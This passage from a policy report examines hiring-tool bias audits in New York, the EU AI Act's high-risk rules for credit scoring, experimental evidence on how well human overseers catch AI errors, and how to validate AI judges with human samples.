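| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study found no audit for 95% of these employers, but it cannot show how many of them broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden a bad result, or put the audit where the students did not find it. Only some of these would be breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but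 still used them elsewhere, so the law may have had effects that a count of audits doesn't measure.

The study has limits. The employers it covered mostly recruit graduates for professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been that fair, but there is evidence that employers withheld bad results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

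### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, after hundreds of hours of searching. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool remains in use, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

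In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the nine low ratios in 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios. One low ratio is enough to include an audit in the 53%, and the reports that Wright and colleagues read had about 30 ratios each on average. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Some may be due to chance, because an audit that compares many small groups will sometimes produce a low ratio even if the tool is fair.

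The audits also contained errors that a reader could find without seeing the tool. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because its denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group. Yet 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. The law requires disclosure of the date when the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of audits. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

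Auditors and vendors still made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants. A job seeker who sees "passed" on an employer's website has little reason to read the tables, and this is the false confidence that the first section described.

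### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint line and repeated one of its reviews. The law firm DLA Piper reports that they judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

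New Yorkers can complain by calling 311, the city's general hotline. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools, and 75% never reached DCWP. Staff sent many callers to other agencies and told one to take the complaint to the employer. Even before calling, an applicant must realise that an employer used a tool and suspect that something is wrong. The call must then reach the right office, and an official must recognise the problem. Low complaint numbers are therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

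DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff read the same material and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. If all 17 are real and include the one DCWP found, the department missed 16 of 17 (94%). The true figure could be lower, since nobody has established how many of the 17 were breaches. The department had not used the workbook it already had for such reviews or sought the help available from the city's technology office.

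The 32 companies came from lists, published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published an audit, so neither review could find employers that had not published one.

In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true in a narrow sense, but the department had a complaint line that lost most test calls and a review that found almost nothing, so it was poorly placed to find such evidence. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that carries out these bias audits. The department agreed to:

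- publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff to handle them and track each one to its outcome
- consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in investigations

It declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding breaches that no one has complained about, or commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave employers that publish nothing almost as safe from enforcement as before.

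### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

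All this makes active enforcement more likely than it was when the Comptroller's audit appeared. But it is still unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025, and the Comptroller's staff described such actions as rare.

### Which extra layers would have helped

A register of tools, random inspections and logs would each address different failures.

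| Failure | Most useful extra layer | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| An employer wrongly decides that its tool is exempt | Random inspections | Access to the tool and the people who use it |
| An employer hides a bad audit | Register | Auditors who file results directly with the city |
| An audit lapses, or a new one replaces it online | Register | A dated copy of every audit |
| Pooled data hide one employer's disparity | Logs | Scores and outcomes for that employer |
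| A complaint goes to the wrong agency | Random inspections | Inspectors who do not wait for complaints |
| The city overlooks faults in a published audit | None of the three | A second reader |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a register where employers would file a compliant audit before using a tool. On its own, it would have the law's main weakness, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would not file. New York's register of its city agencies' algorithmic tools also relies on the agencies to report them (City & State, 2026). The register of hiring tools would work better if it covered all software that scores or ranks applicants and required employers that claim an exemption to give their reasons. Wright and colleagues similarly propose that the law define a tool by its output, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give that output.

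Random inspections would test those reasons. If one employer in ten used a covered tool without an audit, inspections of 100 randomly chosen employers would find about ten violators, provided the inspectors recognised the violations. Inspections would also give the city its first estimate of how many employers the law covers, which is needed to calculate a compliance rate. In February 2026 DCWP (2026) announced similar inspections of employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered businesses. It could write to them because it had a list of them, but it has no such list for hiring tools.

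Logs would help an inspector most after the first visit. With each applicant's score and outcome, the inspector could recalculate the ratio for one employer at its real cut-off, without relying on data pooled across employers or using the median score as the cut-off. The logs would still lack the sex or race of applicants who declined to give it, so the range of possible values for the ratio would stay wide wherever many declined.

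The failure in the table's last row may be the easiest to fix. Without a new law, DCWP can have a second person re-read a random sample of the audits in which it found nothing wrong.

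## High-risk AI systems in EU law and the human overseer

New York requires one check on hiring tools and leaves each employer to decide whether the law covers its tool. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes a series of checks on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education, policing and lending. The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

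Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank. The model reads an applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates how likely the applicant is to repay a loan. A loan officer sees the score and decides. (A bank that built such a model for its own use would have both sets of duties.)

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk. Under the Act, providers of some listed systems can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but systems that profile people, as credit-scoring models do, don't qualify. Unlike employers in New York, the company therefore can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply.

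### Checks before the sale

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the company to identify the harm its model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through misuse, then reduce that harm and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the company might find that the model can infer ethnic origin from postcodes, remove them and compare refusal rates again. It must also test the model against measures and thresholds it set in advance. These must suit the model's purpose, but the Act does not specify numbers, so a company can set a threshold that allows a wide gap in refusal rates.

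Article 11 also requires the company to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the model's purpose, the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the test results, the arrangements for human oversight and a plan for monitoring the model in use. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that someone can trace a problem later. The Act does not say which fields the log of a credit-scoring system must contain. A log with the date and score of each application but not the inputs would do little to help an applicant find out why the bank refused the loan.

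A conformity assessment under Article 43 then establishes whether the system meets the requirements. For credit scoring, the company does this itself, and no outside body examines the model, the documentation or the test results. The company signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and enters the model in an EU database.

The rules are stricter for some other systems. A provider of biometric identification must go to a notified body if it has not fully applied recognised technical standards. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

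### Checks after the sale

Before the bank first uses the model, it must assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority. For a bank, that is normally the national financial supervisor. Few private deployers have this duty, but lenders that use credit scoring do. The bank must also keep the model's logs, assign trained people to oversee it, and tell applicants that it uses the model. If it refuses a loan, it must explain the model's role on request.

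Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the model's performance for as long as it is in use, much of it from the bank. These data have a gap, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects 1,000 reliable applicants, none of them will appear in the repayment data, and the model may look excellent. The bank could find such errors by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject, but it would lose money on some of these loans, and the Act does not require this.

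Under Article 73, the company must report serious incidents to the authority, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. The term covers deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In lending, these breaches matter most. A single refusal rarely looks like an incident because discrimination shows up in the pattern of thousands of decisions, so someone must look for it before the company can report it.

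| Check on the credit-scoring model | Who carries it out | When an outsider sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Company | If the authority asks |
| Technical documentation | Company | If the authority asks |
| Automatic logs | Company and bank | If the authority asks |
| Human oversight | Company designs it, bank staffs it | If the authority inspects |
| Conformity assessment | Company | If the authority asks |
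| Registration | Company | As soon as the entry is public |
| Monitoring after sale | Company, with the bank's data | If the authority asks |
| Incident reports | Company | When the report arrives |

New York requires an independent auditor to calculate one kind of ratio. The EU requires far more work on a credit-scoring model, but nobody independent has to review that work before the bank starts using the model. Afterwards, the authority can demand the documentation and logs, and in some cases the source code. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These powers help applicants only if the authority has a reason to investigate.

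### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

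| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give December 2027 as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among these systems and warns companies against reading the regulation as a general pause. Some other parts of the AI Act have applied since 2025. New prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, which was also a deadline for marking AI-generated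 content.

According to the compliance software company Modulos, systems already on the market when the new date arrives stay outside the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use have a final deadline. A company therefore has an incentive to launch its credit-scoring model before December 2027. Lenders retrain these models as the economy changes, so how long a model stays exempt will depend largely on whether supervisors treat retraining as a significant design change.

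The delay also means nobody can yet measure how well the Act's checks work together on high-risk systems. However, there is good experimental evidence on one of these checks, human oversight.

### What the overseer has to do

Article 14 requires the company to design the model so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the model's limits, remain aware of their own automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse a score, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

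These articles do not require a person to review every score, and they do not limit the share of wrong scores that reviewers may miss. A bank could formally comply whether its loan officers catch nine in ten wrong scores or only one in ten. Separately, EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other traits with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are some of the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

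A second reviewer reduces the number of false matches that are confirmed, but by less if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both would confirm only 4% if their errors were independent, but about 10% if the errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.4. A second reviewer also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, the pair will reject up to 19%. The word "separately" therefore matters, because a second reviewer who has already seen a colleague's signature is likely to repeat the colleague's mistakes. The Act does not expressly forbid showing the signature to the second reviewer.

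It also matters who the two people are. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport staff did no better on average than untrained people, although individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of nearly 4,000 people with those of face-recognition software. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the study used six commercial and open-source systems, and people who scored highest on a standard test of face recognition agreed with the software most. Agreement sometimes differed between Black and white faces, but not in the same way for every system. The participant's own race also made a difference, according to University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing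 faces than you are?*

The study measured how similar two faces looked to people and to software, so it does not show how many false matches a reviewer would catch. Skilled reviewers may agree with the software because both are right, but they may also share its mistakes, just as Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate language models shared mistakes with each other. An agency that hired only the best recognisers would probably have fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors could be ones the software also made. Dobolyi advises measuring each reviewer's ability, as one would for an AI model.

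### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run the study closest to the case of the bank's loan officer. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI.

The researchers first collected real behaviour for the AI to predict. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The same people received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used each person's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

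That summer, 1,411 professionals acted as employers or lenders. Half worked in human resources and half in retail banking, and equal numbers came from the two countries. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, seeing the six characteristics listed above. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive grades from the fair AI and 477 to receive grades from the generic AI. They told those who received grades which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid more.

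Without AI, the professionals chose the woman in about 54% of the pairs with one man and one woman, other things being equal, and they tended to favour Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the generic AI turned this preference into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the longer report supports the narrower conclusion that both AIs reduced the preference for women, and that the generic AI produced a bias against them among male professionals.

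The nationality result is clearer. Professionals with the generic AI chose Italians less often. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it were as biased against Italians as those who decided alone. The professionals therefore let some of the generic AI's bias through and added their own when the fair AI advised them.

This was not because the professionals accepted whatever the AI recommended. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. They also rated the two AIs equally fair, although they knew which one they had. How much they said they relied on the AI bore no relation to what they had done.

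Lenders with the generic AI got back an average of 110 points on each loan of 100, about the same as those without AI. They would have got back 120 if they had followed the AI's recommendations, though that gain is probably overstated because the researchers trained the AI on the same people it later graded. Still, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. They also doubted whether an AI could grade something as subjective as an interview. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and show decision-makers data on their own performance and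 possible biases. For the bank, that would mean comparing approvals by group after the loan officers have decided. Testing only the model's scores would have found no problem with the fair AI and missed the bias against Italians.

### Physicians with a failing AI

An AI that has worked well for months may also break. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students and 11 experienced doctors. After reading that an AI had been 96% accurate in validation, each participant used its advice to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

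The researchers had in fact written the advice themselves and made it get steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none. For the last ten, they also showed each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened, while the other half had to make their own judgement first and could then revise it. Psychologists call the second method "cognitive forcing" and expect it to stop people from just adopting the machine's answer.

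Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last. On the first ten, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. After that they did better than the AI, but worse than people did without it. The unaided answers of the group that judged first did not get significantly worse as the AI failed. Its members evidently judged many heart sounds correctly and then changed their answers.

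Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer at the start. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the method does harm. But the researchers had predicted the opposite, and their result counts against relying on the method as a simple cure. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, so the researchers suggest that they doubted themselves first.

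Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed. A simple automated check might have detected the change sooner. An AI with the advertised error rates would get four or more answers wrong in such a set of ten only about once in 300 sets, and this one got four wrong in the second set. A hospital that compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses could have flagged the problem then. Such diagnoses often arrive late, and real faults may be subtler than these, but Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction at scale.

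### Teachers who check a harsh grade

People may also correct an AI's mistakes in one direction more than in the other. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so finding the error took little expertise.

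When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for those who believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

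The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness in a machine as a sign of competence. This explanation is tentative because the researchers asked teachers for their opinions of the grader only after the teachers had chosen a grade.

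A wrongly refused loan is an error in the harsh direction. If loan officers behave like these teachers, they will let more unjust refusals stand because a computer produced them, and these errors cannot show up in the bank's repayment data. But the AI label explains only a small part of the problem. Teachers left almost half of the three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, so much of what looks like deference to AI may be the ordinary habit of staying close to a number someone else has supplied.

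### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan drew on earlier evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that they might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the human overseer takes the blame instead of the officials and vendors who chose the system.

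Green would keep the overseer, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. He wants the public to then be able to review that justification and reject it.

The objection applies to private credit scoring too. Article 14 presents human oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the other safeguards. The software company may therefore accept a flaw in its model because it expects loan officers to catch the resulting errors. In the accountants' audit risk model, this is like assuming a low control risk without testing the controls. If the loan officers catch half as many errors as the company assumed, its risk assessment is wrong, and no outsider has to read that assessment before the company sells the software.

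According to BMJ Future Health (2026), US and EU authorities and the World Health Organization also recommend human oversight in medicine, with clinicians approving AI outputs before acting on them. The legal scholar Nicholson Price's approach is almost the opposite of Green's. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his proposal that developers test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts then audit random samples of its work. Clinicians are overstretched, and an AI that is safe without them could reach patients who have no specialist nearby. Green and Price disagree about how readily to adopt such systems, but on either view a developer should not rely on an overseer whose performance nobody has measured.

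### When reviewers do correct machines

People can sometimes oversee machines well under the right conditions, which weakens Green's argument. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, describes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

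People in the experiments also corrected some errors. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten heart sounds, and participants correctly overruled it more than half the time. The Greek teachers corrected most of the harsh mark when it came from a colleague and nearly half of it when it came from an AI.

The hotline staff had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include. In the experiments, by contrast, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw the same six characteristics that the generic AI used, and the physicians had little to go on apart from the recording, whereas in real clinics they would also have examined the patient. These experiments may therefore underestimate what an overseer with separate evidence can do. They are a fair test of an overseer who sees only the data the machine uses, and a bank might well design a loan officer's screen that way.

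Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions that fit the role. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly wrote in a 2025 paper on automated decisions that overseers need the means to intervene, the relevant information and real freedom to overrule the system. A compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, recommends a set procedure for overriding an AI and says overseers need the authority and technical means to switch it off.

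A loan officer could lack any of these. The officer lacks power if every override needs a manager's signature and a refusal needs none. The officer lacks access to the facts if the screen shows a score of 540 but not the missed payment behind it or the applicant's letter explaining it. Self-control suffers when the officer has three minutes for each file at the end of a long day. Intentions suffer if the bank pays a bonus for low defaults, because approving a wrongly rejected applicant then brings the officer a risk and no reward. Articles 14 and 26 cover power and knowledge fairly well. They cover time and pay much less, and a bank could argue that neither falls within the "support" it owes its overseers.

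The bank can also measure how well its officers catch errors. For example, it could slip 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores into their normal work and count how many they correct. If they missed ten, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a plausible range from about 11% to 33%. Even with that imprecision, the software company could use the result to check whether it had assumed too much in its risk assessment. The planted cases should include unjust refusals as well as unsafe approvals, since the teachers' results suggest that officers may be worse at catching the refusals. The Act does not require such a test, but the company could ask for one in the instructions for use, where it must already describe the arrangements for human oversight.

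## AI models as checkers, corrected with human samples

People can read only a small part of what a busy AI system produces, so many organisations use a second model, an AI judge, to read all of it. Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot that answers 100,000 customer questions a month. An AI judge can check every answer, and the bank can find out how far to trust the judge by having people review a sample.

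### Setting up the judge

The bank could set up its judge in five steps:

1. It writes the criteria. "The answer is misleading" leaves too much open, so the bank might define a fault as an answer that contradicts its published terms on a fee, an interest rate or a customer's rights.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the criteria, the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the relevant terms, perhaps with a few examples that people have already marked.
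3. It chooses the form of the verdict. The judge can answer yes or no, give a score, or pick the better of two answers.
4. If the verdict is a score, it sets a threshold above which an answer counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms.
5. It refers flagged answers to a person, who can overrule the judge or contact the customer.

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that works this way on documents such as grant proposals. It assesses one criterion at a time, which keeps each prompt short, and logs every run. Users choose whether the model gives its reasons before or after the score. Reviewers must finish their own assessment before they see the AI's. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one research paper, which illustrates the design but doesn't show how accurate the tool is.

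### Known biases

An AI judge's verdict can depend on features of an answer that are unrelated to its quality. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for seven such biases. Judges may favour the answer they see first, the longer one, the more positive one or the one that most people supposedly prefer. They may also favour wrong answers that sound confident, cite invented experts or include neat headings and equations. Judges also tend to rate their own outputs above those of other models, a bias known as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels saying who produced an answer can push the verdict either way.

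These biases vary greatly between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. They showed pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points off and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Yet Flash and Qwen each gave almost the same verdicts every time they judged the same pairs, so a bank that tested only for consistency would have rated both highly.

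Answer length had almost no effect on any of the 21 judges, although earlier studies had found a strong effect. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions for comparing answers, so this result may not hold for a judge with different instructions. The bank's judge reads one answer at a time, so position can't bias it, but length still could.

### How often judges agree with experts

The usual test of a judge is how often it agrees with human experts, but the raw percentage is misleading when faults are rare. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are faulty, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

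κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that passes everything has a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. On one widely used set of comparisons, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a κ of only about 0.48.

How often AI judges agree with humans depends heavily on the task. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) found 95% agreement between a judge and trained annotators on 3,864 narrow items from a medical scoring guide. On open-ended legal tasks, *LexRubric* (2026) found 79% agreement with experts and a κ of 0.59. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found 13 studies that reported the correlation between judges' and experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and open-ended counselling was among the tasks at the low end.

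Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely anyone can expect an AI judge to agree with them. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with physicians on five medical tasks, giving Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 the same scoring guides that the physicians had used.

| Task | Best of the three judges, agreement with physicians | Agreement between physicians |
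|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | 91% (Claude) | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |
| Published case reports | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Decisions on managing patients | 84% (Claude) | 95% |

No single judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time, so choosing the right model mattered more than refining it. The judges showed no systematic preference for their own outputs. Training a much smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points. Putting scored examples in the prompt did not reliably help.

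A panel of AI judges is not a dependable remedy either, as expected when models share errors. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges generally agreed with specialists on which AI tool was best but not on how the others ranked. The average correlation between a panel's rankings and the specialists' was about zero.

A judge that is accurate on one criterion may also be inaccurate on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. The bank's judge might be good at spotting a wrong interest rate but often miss a wrong statement of customers' rights.

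### Correcting the judge with a sample

Even with a high agreement rate, the bank doesn't know how many of the chatbot's answers are faulty. Prediction-powered inference can estimate this number using a biased judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to building better judges. The method measures the judge's bias on a small set of human labels and subtracts it.

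Record a 1 for each answer with a fault and a 0 for each answer without one. Then:

estimated fault rate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human − judge) in a random sample

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 100,000 answers. Reviewers then read 1,000 answers chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and get these results:

| | Reviewers find a fault | Reviewers find no fault | Total |
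|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge passes the answer | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge missed 30 faults and raised 10 false alarms, so the average difference is (30 − 10) ÷ 1,000, or 2 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 8% gives an estimate of 10%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of this estimate. In simpler notation, it is:

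variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the share of answers that the judge flags, and n is the number that only the judge has read. In the human sample, m is the number of answers, d is the share on which the judge and the reviewers disagree, and b is the average difference between them. For the bank:

0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 99,000 + (0.04 − 0.02²) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.00004

The square root is about 0.64 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points. The true fault rate is therefore probably between 8.8% and 11.2%. This calculation assumes that the sample is random, the reviewers are right, the answers are independent and the judge stays the same.

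If the bank ignored the judge and used only the 1,000 human reviews, it would also get 10%, but with a margin of 1.9 points. It would need about 2,230 reviews to narrow that margin to 1.2 points without the judge. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so running the judge on another 100,000 answers would hardly narrow the margin.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge had missed 60 faults and raised 40 false alarms, the correction would still be 2 points and the estimate 10%, but the margin would be almost 2 points, wider than without the judge. PPI++, a refined version of the method, avoids this by giving less weight to a judge that predicts human labels badly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human labels, and considers a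 judge below 0.2 not worth using. The first judge here scores 0.58 and the second 0.15.

The correction gives the bank a better estimate of how many chatbot answers are faulty, but it doesn't fix them. About 10,000 of the 100,000 answers are faulty, and the judge has flagged only about 7,000 of those. The bank knows that roughly 3,000 more customers have received wrong information, but it doesn't know which ones. The judge missed these answers even though its verdicts match the reviewers' on 96% of answers, with a κ of 0.76, which many researchers would call substantial agreement.

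### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often report a high agreement rate and then analyse the AI judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows how this can go wrong with a simulated example in which a developer tells a chatbot to write more plainly. The new version is about 1.5 points better out of 25, but the raw scores show no improvement because its answers are shorter and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The judge still looks reliable when checked against human labels, with an agreement statistic of 0.83. Correcting the scores with human labels for 15 items in each version gives an estimated gain of 1.4 points, with a range from 0.5 to 2.3.

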